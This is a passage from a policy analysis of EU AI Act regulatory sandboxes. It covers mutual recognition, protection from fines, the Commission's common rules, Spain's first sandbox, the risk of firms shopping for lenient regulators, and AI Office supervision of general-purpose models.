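France objected to Malta's crypto licensing because France had to admit the firms that Malta licensed. Other countries would have the same reason to object to a lenient AI sandbox only if its results bound them. Two articles of the AI Act, both amended in July 2026, determine whether the results are binding. One of them contains a mutual recognition clause that at first looks like a passport.

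### From application to exit report

Under Article 58 of the AI Act, any current or prospective provider of an AI system may apply to any national sandbox. It must meet the eligibility and selection criteria, but the article does not require it to have an office in the country that runs the sandbox. A payment company, by contrast, must have its head office in the country that licenses it. An AI provider may also apply jointly with a customer that would use its system. The authority has three months to decide. Start-ups and other small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) take part free of charge, except for any exceptional costs.

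An accepted firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods of the test. The law sets no maximum length. The test should last as long as the project's complexity and scale require, and the authority can extend it.

The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* sets out the sandbox authority's role. The authority must advise the firm on how to meet the AI Act's requirements and help it identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority must help supervise that processing. The sandbox authority keeps all its ordinary powers. It can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if a significant risk has no effective remedy, and must then inform the AI Office.

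Article 57 also directs authorities to use their legal discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". That instruction applies to every authority, but one that wants to be lenient can cite it as legal justification.

When a firm leaves the sandbox, the authority gives it an exit report that describes what the firm and authority did, the results and the lessons. If the firm asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities the firm completed successfully. The firm can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. It can also show them to a market surveillance authority that checks the product later.

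The exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree. Even the Commission and the European AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, need the firm's consent to read it. A firm can therefore limit who sees an unflattering report, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a sandbox gives every firm a good one.

### Protection from fines

A firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for infringing the AI Act. If another regulator, such as the data protection authority, actively supervised the system and gave guidance, the firm is also protected from administrative fines under the law that regulator enforces. Without this protection, a provider that breaches the requirements for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher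 for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs.

This protection from fines goes further than the FCA's informal steer, which a firm follows at its own risk. It makes the choice of authority more important. Suppose an authority advises a firm that a crude test for bias is sufficient. The firm runs the test in good faith, and its product is later found to discriminate. The lenient advice protects the firm from a fine. If a stricter authority had asked for a better test, the firm would have spent more for the same protection.

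The scope of this protection is uncertain. Article 57 rules out fines by "the authorities" without limiting this to the country of the sandbox, so it probably binds a French authority even if the firm tested in Spain. It is less clear whether the protection continues once the firm leaves the sandbox and starts selling. The requirement to keep to the plan suggests that only the test is covered. But most duties in the AI Act begin when a product goes on the market, so a protection that ended with the test would cover little. A firm would be unwise to rely on the broader reading until a court confirms it.

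The protection applies only to administrative fines. A firm remains liable under ordinary EU and national liability law for any damage its experiment causes to other people. The authority can still order the firm to change the system or stop the test.

### The Commission's common rules

Article 58 leaves the details to the Commission, which must set common principles for all sandboxes to avoid fragmentation. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487.

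The draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), let any interested provider apply with a system that was not yet on the market or was about to undergo a substantial modification. The authority then had to consider at least five things:

- whether the firm needed the sandbox because of a specific regulatory or practical problem
- how much regulators and the sector could learn from the project
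- its contribution to the public interest and EU policy
- its maturity and economic viability
- how innovative the system was

Most of these criteria resemble the FCA's, but the draft did not include the FCA's requirement that firms aim the product at the host country's market. A company could therefore test in Malta without planning to have any Maltese customers. This is reasonable in a single market, but it removes one of the simplest obstacles to sandbox shopping.

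The draft also let authorities charge larger companies a fee in proportion to the costs. A company without an office or branch in the EU would have to pay a participation fee and appoint a representative in the EU who could be held responsible for its participation. An American developer with a subsidiary in Dublin would presumably apply through it and avoid both requirements.

The draft only required authorities to take account of the templates that the AI Board adopts. Under the recitals of the final version, in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian website's entry on the regulation, authorities should apply the templates and may depart from them only where this is strictly necessary and justified. This should make application forms, sandbox plans and exit reports look much the same across the EU. It will do less to align the underlying judgements, because two authorities can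 fill in the same template after asking for very different evidence, much as Malta and its critics disagreed while applying the same regulation.

The Commission gave authorities more freedom over selection. The recitals allow them to add their own reasonable and proportionate criteria, which national strategies and priorities may justify. An authority could use such criteria to favour projects that benefit its own economy, which would put foreign applicants at a disadvantage. It could also use them to attract foreign applicants, for instance by prioritising a sector that the government wants to build up.

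The rule on fees has become more precise. Authorities may charge large firms the actual cost of the services they receive, but must not discriminate between those firms. Charging is optional, so a country could still offer its sandbox free to large firms, within the EU's limits on state aid, although the saving would be trivial for a frontier developer.

Applicants also gained clearer rights. The draft already let them appeal against a rejection, and the final recitals add that they should be heard, have access to their file and receive reasons. A rejected firm can appeal instead of trying another country, although applying elsewhere may well be faster. The draft did not require applicants to disclose whether another sandbox had rejected them.

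### The data protection supervisor's comments

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented on the draft on 6 March 2026. It doubted that authorities could assess a project's economic viability, a criterion that is not in the AI Act, and asked for objective measures if the Commission kept that criterion. The final recitals mention a proposal's maturity but not its economic viability.

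Much of the opinion dealt with the boundary between AI law and data protection law. Article 59 of the AI Act lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data inside a sandbox. For all other projects, the EDPS wanted the Commission to state explicitly that a firm still needs a valid legal basis under data protection law. It also wanted each sandbox plan to specify the categories of personal data and the safeguards. The final recitals require data protection authorities to be involved but contain no explicit statement about the legal basis. A firm might therefore get different answers from different countries about whether it may use, say, old job applications in a test. These differences could matter more to an AI developer than the selection criteria, since data is often what it most needs.

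The EDPS also suggested sandboxes for particular technologies, not just particular sectors. It gave large language models as an example, because what a regulator learns about why they hallucinate or show bias is useful in many sectors. Otherwise, a hospital project and a banking project might each address only the effects of the same fault in the underlying model. The final recitals still describe only sector-specific sandboxes as an option, so the Commission does not seem to have taken up the idea.

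The Commission did accept some of the smaller requests. It removed an incorrect reference to a consultation with the European Data Protection Board and extended the recital on appeals to cover EU as well as national procedures. The second change matters if an EU body runs its own sandbox.

### Recognition without approval

Article 58 requires the Commission to ensure that participation in any member state's sandbox is "mutually and uniformly recognised" and has the same legal effects across the EU. This wording is stronger than any in the Global Financial Innovation Network's cross-border tests, where each regulator judged a firm for itself. But participation does not give a firm permission to sell, so this recognition is not a passport.

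According to the final recitals in Europalov, completing a sandbox test does not approve a system for the market or create a presumption of conformity, which would oblige authorities to treat the system as lawful until someone showed otherwise. The draft added that neither the exit report nor the written proof counts as a declaration of conformity, the document in which a provider formally takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements.

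The two rules are compatible because participation can have the same small effects everywhere. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk products, must take the documents "positively into account". This is meant to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The table compares this with the passports for payment and crypto firms.

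| | Financial passport | AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm obtains | A licence | An exit report and, on request, written proof |
| Can it sell without this? | No | Yes |
| Does it authorise sales at home? | Yes | No |
| Effect in other member states | They must let the firm operate | They must give the documents favourable consideration |
| Who mainly supervises sales abroad | The home authority | For most systems, the market surveillance authority where the product is on sale |
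| What a dissatisfied country can do | Usually has to turn to the home authority first | Investigate, order corrections and restrict sales itself |
| How long it lasts | Until the licence ends | The documents describe one completed test |

The difference in the second row matters most. A payment company cannot operate lawfully without a licence, so it has to satisfy some authority. Most providers of high-risk AI can skip the sandbox and carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They then sign the declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and sell throughout the EU. No authority needs to approve the product in advance, so a lenient authority cannot offer them easier access to the market.

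Other countries also keep the power to correct a lax decision. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, any member state's market surveillance authority can investigate a system it has reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It can order the provider to correct the system and, if the provider does not, restrict the system's use or withdraw it from the national market. Other member states and the Commission can object only afterwards. France could have used a power like this against crypto firms licensed in Malta.

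In the earlier inequality, r is close to 1 for an AI sandbox because every member state must recognise the result. But M, the saving on access to the wider market, is small. Article 58 guarantees the same modest benefit throughout the EU.

The benefit will be larger for some products. A medical device that contains AI usually needs a certificate from a notified body, and an exit report could save the manufacturer a lot of time if it spares it from repeating expensive tests. But the manufacturer can also choose any notified body in the EU that covers its type of device, and the certificate is valid in every member state. As with Lithuania's payment companies, a firm seeking leniency therefore has more to gain from the approval that gives market access than from the sandbox test.

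### The prediction of "sandbox arbitrage"

Ahern expects national sandboxes to take different approaches, which could undermine uniform interpretation of the AI Act and encourage innovators to engage in "sandbox arbitrage". Marcelin points to the authorities' unequal staff and funding and is concerned that such arbitrage would make enforcement of the Act inconsistent.

The final rules support part of this prediction. Firms may apply wherever they like, without moving their head office or promising to sell in the host country. The law gives authorities discretion and encourages them to use it in favour of innovation. The first two of the five conditions for harmful shopping, differences in strictness and freedom of choice, therefore seem likely to hold. Moving also costs far less than it did for the payment companies that went to Lithuania.

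The third condition, that admission brings something valuable, is harder to satisfy. Designers cannot easily make a sandbox more valuable without also encouraging firms to shop around. Marcelin cites work by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, who treat an easier conformity assessment after the test as one feature designers can adjust, and who seek a balance that attracts innovators while securing compliance. If lawmakers had given the exit report a presumption of conformity, more firms would have wanted one, and a report from the most lenient authority would have carried the same presumption as any other.

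Joint sandboxes are one way to reduce the number of sandboxes a firm can choose from. Member states can meet their obligation by setting up a sandbox together or joining an existing one, provided that it covers each of them equally well. The final recitals encourage this partly to save resources and make enforcement more consistent. If the three Baltic states shared a sandbox, a firm would have two fewer authorities to compare, and the shared one could afford more specialists. However, if the joint sandbox were lenient, all three countries would be affected.

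The Commission could also use the annual reports that authorities must publish on their sandboxes to watch for shopping as it develops. Article 57 requires these reports to cover progress, results, incidents and lessons, but not where participants came from or whether they had applied elsewhere. The AI Board, which is responsible for the reporting template, could easily add both questions. Without this information, a sandbox that attracts many foreign firms through shopping may just look successful.

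### Why firms may stay away

Ahern also gives reasons to doubt that firms will want to enter AI sandboxes. Participation is voluntary, the authority cannot relax legal rules during the test, and success brings no presumption of conformity. Firms may also worry about confidentiality. If few apply, shopping will be rare however much the sandboxes differ. Her first argument, about how firms choose between sandboxes, can still hold, but these doubts are a reason to expect less shopping than it alone would imply.

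A fintech firm often needs a licence before it can serve its first customer, so a sandbox that grants a limited licence solves a real problem. The AI Act, by contrast, does not apply to research, development and testing before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so an AI firm can train its system and test it in the laboratory without permission from any AI authority. At that stage a sandbox has few rules to waive, apart from data protection law, where Article 59 gives some public-interest projects an advantage.

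Other EU sandboxes can be more flexible because they can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal behind them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The AI Act leaves these other sandboxes unaffected, so a member state could exempt a delivery robot from a national traffic rule in one sandbox while advising its developer on the AI Act in another. A country's sandboxes might then together attract firms even though its AI sandbox offered no exemptions.

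It is less clear whether concerns about confidentiality discourage sandbox shopping. A firm in a sandbox shows its unfinished product to officials who may later have to police it. Under the draft, the sandbox authority would also have to pass on further information if a market surveillance authority requested it during a later check. The sandbox authority could publish key findings from the exit report, and information in the sandbox plan would be treated as open to disclosure unless the firm had marked it confidential. These rules could deter a firm from using sandboxes at all. But a firm that wants protection from fines and has something to hide might look for an authority that asks few questions.

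Firms that want to show they comply can also follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has officially adopted for the purpose. Authorities must then presume that the firm's system meets the corresponding requirements, a presumption that a sandbox cannot offer. But most of these standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others appear, a firm that does not know how much testing is enough has good reason to ask an authority. Demand for sandboxes could therefore be highest in their first years, when national authorities have the least experience and guidance.

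A firm that mainly wants to try its product on real users can do so outside a sandbox, under Article 60. It submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where it will run the test. Under the article as adopted in 2024, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise, and the test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

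Article 60 originally covered only high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. According to the recitals of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers extended it to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. For a further group that includes cars and aircraft, each member state can decide whether to allow real-world tests, and must adopt a framework for them if it does. This creates new differences between countries, which a carmaker might well compare.

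Testing under Article 60 gives a firm little chance to benefit from another country's leniency. A firm that wants to test in Germany needs the German authority's approval, even if another country quickly approved the same test. The firm also gets no exit report and no special protection from fines. A firm that only needs realistic data might still prefer Article 60 testing to a sandbox, because it can start sooner and has to explain less to the authority.

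### A recruitment firm chooses a sandbox

Suppose a small firm in country A has built software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the software must meet the AI Act's strictest product requirements from 2 December 2027, four months after every member state must have a sandbox. The firm plans to launch in 2028 and expects most of its customers to be employers in a larger member state, C. It can apply to A's strict sandbox or to a lenient one in country B. The figures that follow are invented.

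The authority in A wants the firm to run the software on 10,000 past applications, 2,000 of them from people over 55, and compare how it treats different groups. This would cost the firm €150,000, including staff time and paperwork. The authority in B would accept a test on 500 applications, 100 of them from people over 55, which would cost €40,000. Applying abroad adds €20,000 for lawyers and translation. The firm therefore saves €90,000 by choosing B, even if no other country gives any weight to the result. In the earlier inequality, S is €110,000 and c is €20,000, so S alone exceeds c.

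Suppose the software shortlists 27 percent of younger applicants but only 20 percent of equally qualified applicants over 55. A's test has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points and would almost certainly detect this 7-point gap. B's test has a margin of error of about 9 points and would miss the gap roughly two times out of three. B's exit report might then truthfully record that the test found no significant difference by age.

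The firm carries out its own conformity assessment, as providers of recruitment software are allowed to, and cites the exit report in its documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity and starts selling in C. It did not need B's permission, and A's permission would not have helped. The exit report has not sped anything up, because no notified body was involved.

A year later, a trade union in C complains that the software discriminates against older applicants. C's market surveillance authority has to take B's exit report positively into account, but the report shows that the firm tested few applications. The authority can ask B for more information, run a larger test itself and order the firm to correct the software. If the firm refuses, the authority can stop sales in C and notify the other member states.

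Whether the firm profits from choosing B depends on how likely the fault is to be discovered. Suppose that correcting the software after launch costs €500,000 more than correcting it before, including refunds to employers. The firm then loses by choosing B if the chance of discovery is above 18 percent, because the expected cost exceeds the €90,000 it gains. If the firm could also be fined, the threshold would fall to about 14 percent for an SME with a turnover of €5 million, which faces a maximum fine of €150,000. The protection from fines therefore makes the lenient sandbox slightly more attractive, provided that the protection continues after the firm leaves.

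Market surveillance in the other countries affects the result much more than the fine does. If C's authority has only three inspectors for all the AI products on its market and few applicants learn why software rejected them, the chance of discovery could easily be below 14 percent. The power to correct a lax decision quickly helps little if nobody notices the decision. Employers may do some of the checking, because they can face discrimination claims over their hiring. A large employer in C could ask to see the exit report and would probably prefer one based on 10,000 applications, but a small one might see only that the software had been through an official sandbox.

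The firm could also stay out of sandboxes altogether. About half of the €60,000 it would spend in B might go on tests it has to run anyway for its own assessment. The other €30,000 would buy an exit report to show customers and protection from a fine of at most €150,000. The protection alone would be worth €30,000 only if the firm put the chance of a fine above 20 percent. A firm that cared only about avoiding scrutiny would therefore probably stay out of even the lenient sandbox, unless the report impressed its customers.

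## Spain's AI sandbox and the differences between member states

So far, few firms have had a real choice between a strict AI sandbox and a lenient one. Spain is the only member state known to have taken companies' AI systems through a sandbox from application to exit. Its first round ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and included two recruitment products.

### A rehearsal under national law

Spain created its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, nine months before the AI Act came into force. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so the government took the sandbox's rules from the Council's draft of November 2022. The decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), lapses once the AI Act takes effect in Spain. It states that a participant's self-assessment of compliance has no effect outside the sandbox. No other member state had to give the results any weight, so r in the earlier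 inequality was zero.

Foreign firms could not easily join Spain's sandbox. A provider had to be resident in Spain, have a permanent establishment there or join a group led by a Spanish-based applicant, and all communication had to be in Spanish. The government wanted every participant to be under Spanish jurisdiction, and argued that it could insist on this while the EU had no common law on AI. The AI Act is now that common law and does not require a local office, so Spain will probably have to drop the residence rule for its next sandbox.

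Participants got no relief from existing law. They had to comply with data protection law, intellectual property law and the product rules of their sector, and they were liable for harm caused by their own fault or breach. They were volunteering to meet the Act's high-risk requirements before those requirements applied, so the sandbox had no AI rules to waive.

### Forty-four applications for twelve places

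In December 2024, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) invited applications for up to 12 places, all for high-risk systems. It received 44 applications. Officials scored each system on criteria that included innovation, social or business impact, transparency and maturity, and they also favoured small firms and start-ups.

The ministry then admitted the two best systems in each sector, plus a third for laboratory diagnostics. Its final decision, the *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025), came out 12 weeks after applications closed. It lists 29 unsuccessful applications, with the reasons for each.

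| Main reason for rejection | Applications |
|---|---|
| Below a minimum score for innovation, impact or overall quality | 11 |
| Not shown to be a high-risk system | 9 |
| Good enough, but two others in the sector scored higher | 8 |
| The provider already had another system admitted | 1 |

The eight systems that lost out to others in their sector matter most for sandbox shopping. They met every minimum, and six of them scored higher than the lowest-scoring system admitted, which had faced less competition in its sector. One was a Banco de Sabadell model for predicting which customers are financially vulnerable. If the firm behind one of these systems now applied to a sandbox in another country, it would look as if it were shopping for leniency, even though Spain had turned it away for lack of places.

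### Who took part

*El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) describes the 12 systems. One ranks candidates on the job site InfoJobs, and another, from the start-up Shakers, matches freelancers with projects. Others score borrowers' credit, check the age of people buying tobacco from vending machines, recognise faces in crowds and phone patients to monitor their health.

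It is unclear whether any participant was foreign. In April 2025, the ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized firms and six start-ups to attend the first meeting, including one French entity that it did not name. But the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) describes the same 18 firms and six start-ups as applicants. All 12 providers admitted appear to be Spanish legal entities. The French entity may have been a partner of one of them or an unsuccessful applicant. The ministry may also have meant Airbus, whose Spanish subsidiary took part. Nothing suggests that a company set up in Spain to get into the sandbox.

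No developer of a large general-purpose model took part. The decree allowed such models in because others could build them into high-risk systems, but the 2024 call was only for systems that were already high-risk. Airbus brought an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini and answers workers' questions about operating instructions, so a frontier model went through the sandbox as a component of another company's product. The ministry rejected an application called CapibaraGPT because its documents did not show that it was high-risk. A general chat assistant would probably have failed for the same reason.

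### From training to self-assessment

Participants first received training and advice on the requirements for high-risk systems. Each then agreed a plan with the ministry and adapted its system to meet the requirements, which covered risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and security. Independent experts were available to help.

Next, the participant assessed its own compliance, submitted the documents and defended its assessment before officials. If the documents fell short, it had to correct them within three months or leave. It also had to plan how it would monitor the system once customers were using it. The exercise was closer to a supervised compliance course than to the FCA's tests, in which firms tried out products on real customers.

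Eleven of the 12 systems completed the sandbox, and the ministry awarded diplomas in June 2026. In the FCA's first cohort, three quarters of firms completed their tests. A British firm could fail for lack of customers, whereas a Spanish participant mainly had to satisfy officials who had spent a year helping it. Spain had also rejected immature systems at the start. Its higher completion rate therefore does not show that it was more lenient.

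The ministry did not pay participants. After Shakers applied, its chief executive, Nico de Luis, told the news site Sifted that with some financial support the company could have hired another person to handle the paperwork and communication with the government. Staff time may be the main burden of a free sandbox for a small firm, and working in a foreign language would take more of it.

The most useful product of the sandbox may be its technical guides, which Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, published in December 2025, according to Marcelin. They explain how to meet the high-risk requirements while most of the official standards are still missing. Any company can read them, including those that Spain rejected and those that operate only in other member states, so firms have less to gain by going abroad for advice. But the government went too far when it argued in the decree that sharing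 the guides meant participants gained no competitive advantage, because general guides can't resolve questions about a particular product. If authorities elsewhere adopt the guides, differences between countries will also narrow.

### Who will run the other sandboxes

Most other designs exist only as plans. The table shows who runs or is due to run the sandbox in six countries. The last four entries are based on Ahern's June 2025 survey, and those countries' plans may have changed since.

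| Country | Operator | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Digital ministry for the first round, AESIA for the next | First round ended in June 2026 |
| Germany | Network regulator, with Hesse's digital ministry and the federal data protection commissioner | Simulation, with a final report in March 2026 |
| Lithuania | Innovation Agency and communications regulator | Preparing since October 2024 |
| Latvia | National AI Centre | Enabling law passed in 2025 |
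| Finland | Transport and communications agency | Drafting a law |
| Czechia | Standards agency | Planning |

Germany has prepared for a sandbox without opening one. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, the three authorities began the simulation in May 2025 and worked through two cases from medical AI. They produced a guide to the high-risk requirements for medical devices and a report on how to run a real sandbox.

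CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a note based on a Brussels workshop and written expert contributions, mentions a national pilot that looks like the German one. One contributor thought the pilot was most useful for revealing where laws overlap or conflict. A company with an AI medical device may have to satisfy the AI Act, data protection law and medical device law, and can get contradictory advice from the three authorities responsible.

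To deal with this problem, Luxembourg plans to give firms a single point of contact, while Ireland divides enforcement of the AI Act among many existing authorities. Ahern expects the single contact to attract more applicants, other things being equal. The difference may be smaller in practice, because many authorities can work behind one contact. Several contributors to the CybeRights note propose that one authority coordinate the advice and bring in others only when a case requires it.

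A bill that the Spanish government approved in May 2026 would let other market surveillance authorities open sandboxes for their own sectors alongside AESIA's. The authorities responsible for the relevant fundamental rights would have to take part in every sandbox. A firm might then be able to choose between sandboxes within Spain, although tying each one to a sector should limit the overlap. Some participants in the Brussels workshop wanted a single AI office in each country, partly to reduce the risk of arbitrage between different kinds of sandbox.

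### Capacity and speed, or strictness

The visible differences between member states are in capacity and speed. Spain presented its plan in June 2022, opened applications two and a half years later and finished in June 2026 with 11 systems. Germany has simulated two cases. In June 2025, Ahern found no detailed public plans in 16 countries, including France, Italy and Ireland.

Experience with fintech explains little of this. Eight of the ten countries that had an AI sandbox or definite plans for one had run a fintech sandbox, but so had 11 of the other 17. Malta had no detailed plans, even though its digital innovation authority has run a sandbox for technology products since 2022. Lithuania moved early, as it did in payments, but the Bank of Lithuania is not due to run the AI sandbox. The new operators will therefore have to build their own reputation with foreign firms.

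Some authorities may be stricter than others, but nobody can measure this yet. A comparison would need at least two authorities to have judged similar systems, and only Spain has taken real applicants through a full sandbox. Fees and exemptions also vary little between countries, because the AI Act makes sandboxes free for small firms everywhere and no authority can waive the Act's requirements.

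For now, firms are therefore more likely to go abroad for a sandbox place, a quick answer or specialist staff than for leniency. A maker of medical software might reasonably prefer Germany, whose authorities have already worked through two medical cases, to a country where a transport agency is in charge. A supplier of software to employers might prefer Spain because AESIA's guides are based partly on two recruitment systems, and neither choice would weaken protection elsewhere.

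An understaffed authority could still become lenient if it admitted everyone who applied, whereas Spain rejected most applicants. Spain's next sandbox should have some protection against this, because an authority would have to demonstrate sufficient resources for its sandbox, according to *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI*, a summary of the Spanish bill by the consultancy Management Solutions. But a slow, understaffed sandbox is unattractive even to a firm that wants light scrutiny, so the main concern is a sandbox that combines low scrutiny with quick decisions.

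### One sandbox, then a later deadline

Ahern counted one working AI sandbox in June 2025, and The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* gave the same figure in May 2026. The count depends on what qualifies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described Denmark's sandbox as operational too, probably because the Danish data protection authority already ran one for AI projects that raise data protection questions. Ahern did not count Denmark's as a sandbox under the AI Act. By a strict definition, Spain's would not qualify either, since it ran under a national decree.

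The figure for the end of 2026 is uncertain. Spain's first round closed in June, and at that point the ministry had announced only that new calls would follow. The EU may have had no sandbox in operation that summer unless another country opened one in time. Any sandbox that opened after May has had at most about half a year to operate, and an authority can take three months just to decide on an application.

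EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, as part of the Digital Omnibus. They do not seem to have given a specific reason for the delay, but slow national preparations were among their reasons for the omnibus as a whole. Only one sandbox existed across the 27 member states, so the original deadline was unrealistic. The Commission was also late, adopting the common rules for sandboxes in November 2026, three months after the original deadline. A country that met that deadline would have had to design its sandbox from draft rules and perhaps rebuild it afterwards.

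The delay should slightly reduce the scope for shopping. Most countries can now start from common rules, whereas under the old deadline each would have had to improvise. The delay also leaves firms with hardly any sandboxes to choose from before mid-2027.

### Joint sandboxes and the EUSAiR pilots

Member states can also share a sandbox, but Ahern found no sign in 2025 that any of them planned to. She notes that fintech offers few encouraging examples, and the Global Financial Innovation Network's record supports her point, since 38 applications led to only two live tests. An AI sandbox would be easier to share than a fintech one because every member state applies the same Act, but the partners would still have to agree on staff, money and language. Countries can also cooperate more loosely by observing another country's sandbox, as the Spanish ministry invited them to do.

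The EU has put more effort into a common pilot, EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI (EUSAiR), a two-year, EU-funded project that works with the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute, its task is to develop common frameworks for sandboxes and strengthen the legal and technical skills of the authorities that will run them. Officials in Latvia and Portugal are more likely to ask for similar evidence if they learn from the same cases.

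EUSAiR also ran pilots from October 2025 to June 2026 in which companies could check their systems against the AI Act with expert help, in real or simulated conditions. The Bundesnetzagentur told German companies that the pilots were open to firms of every size and sector and that up to 90 cases could be considered. That limit is more than seven times the number Spain admitted, although the actual number of cases may have been much lower.

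Firms that only wanted advice could get it from EUSAiR without comparing countries. But the project cannot make a national authority follow its frameworks, and its shared training is most useful to authorities that want to be consistent. The training would do little to stop a government that had decided to attract AI companies by requiring less of them.

### What would reveal shopping

The public evidence of how firms behave comes mainly from one Spanish round, which drew 44 applications. A residence rule kept most foreign firms out, and no other country had to recognise the results. This evidence therefore cannot confirm Ahern's prediction of sandbox arbitrage or count against it.

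Better evidence on sandbox shopping would start with each applicant's home country. Spain's decision lists applicants' names, sectors and scores, but not where they come from. A sandbox with almost no foreign applicants could hardly be attracting much shopping, though a large foreign share would not prove that shopping was happening.

Tracking firms that apply elsewhere after a rejection would be more revealing, and Spain has already published half of what a researcher would need. Of the applications it rejected, 11 scored below a minimum and eight failed only because there were no places left. If one of the 11 firms later entered another country's sandbox with much the same system, that country's standards would probably be lower, whereas entry by one of the eight would show only that the other country had room. Researchers could make this comparison only if other authorities published the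 names of their participants and, ideally, of the applicants they rejected. Some firms would object, because a public rejection can put off investors.

The annual reports required by Article 57(16) are the obvious place for such data. Spain's bill would make them public, according to Management Solutions. But authorities do not have to include participants' home countries or earlier rejections, and the first report is not due until a year after a sandbox opens. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day would have until August 2028 to report. With a dozen participants per round, a pattern could take several more years to appear.

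## Supervision of general-purpose AI by the EU AI Office

National sandboxes under the AI Act admit AI systems but not models, so a frontier model can enter one only as a component of a system. Google's Gemini, for example, went through Spain's sandbox as part of an Airbus assistant. The European Commission alone enforces the duties of model developers, and since August 2026 its AI Office has also been the only supervisor of many systems that these developers build on their own models. A developer like OpenAI or Anthropic therefore mostly cannot choose its supervisor, unlike the payment and crypto companies that went to Lithuania and Malta.

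### Two layers of supervision

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. All providers must, among other things, document their models and give information to firms that build on them. If a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also evaluate it, limit the risks and report serious incidents. Providers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the code creates no presumption of conformity, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI.

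A developer's duties and enforcer do not depend on where it has its European office. A company that moved from Dublin to Valletta would keep both, so S and M in the earlier inequality would be zero for its model.

National market surveillance authorities normally supervise the AI systems sold in their countries, but they sometimes depend on the AI Office for information. An authority investigating a high-risk system built on somebody else's model may need to know how the model behaves or what its developer tested, and the start-up that built the system may not know. If the authority cannot get the information itself, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, under Article 75(3) in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

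### Systems under the AI Office alone

The original AI Act already gave the AI Office powers over a system whose provider had also developed the model, but it did not make them exclusive. The amended Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider or companies in the same corporate group developed both the model and the system
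- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or constitute one, whoever developed the model

The EU's Digital Services Act defines very large platforms and search engines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Four kinds of system in the first group stay with national authorities:

1. systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, machinery and cars
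2. systems for critical infrastructure, such as the safety components of an electricity grid (point 2 of Annex III)
3. systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6)
4. systems for the administration of justice (part of point 8 of Annex III)

The drafting of the third exception leaves it unclear how much it covers for the police and border guards, because Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, whose high-risk systems it assigns to the national financial supervisor. The fourth exception covers only part of point 8. Point 8 also lists systems intended to influence elections, and the AI Office still supervises those if the same group developed the model.

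The AI Office has exclusive power over the provider of a system. It has the same power over a deployer, an organisation that uses the system, only if the deployer belongs to the provider's group. A hospital that uses a developer's chat assistant therefore answers to its national authority for its own conduct.

Without the rule on corporate groups, a developer could have put its assistant in a subsidiary in a lenient country and argued that the subsidiary, as a separate provider, fell under that country's authority. The developer could still sell access to the model and let an independent company build the assistant, but few would give up their main product to get a different supervisor.

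The rule leaves a larger gap for big technology companies that use other developers' models. If such a company builds an assistant on a model from outside its group, national authorities supervise the assistant however many customers it has, unless it is part of a very large platform or search engine. The company can also apply to any national sandbox. Two assistants built on the same model and with similar numbers of users could therefore have different supervisors.

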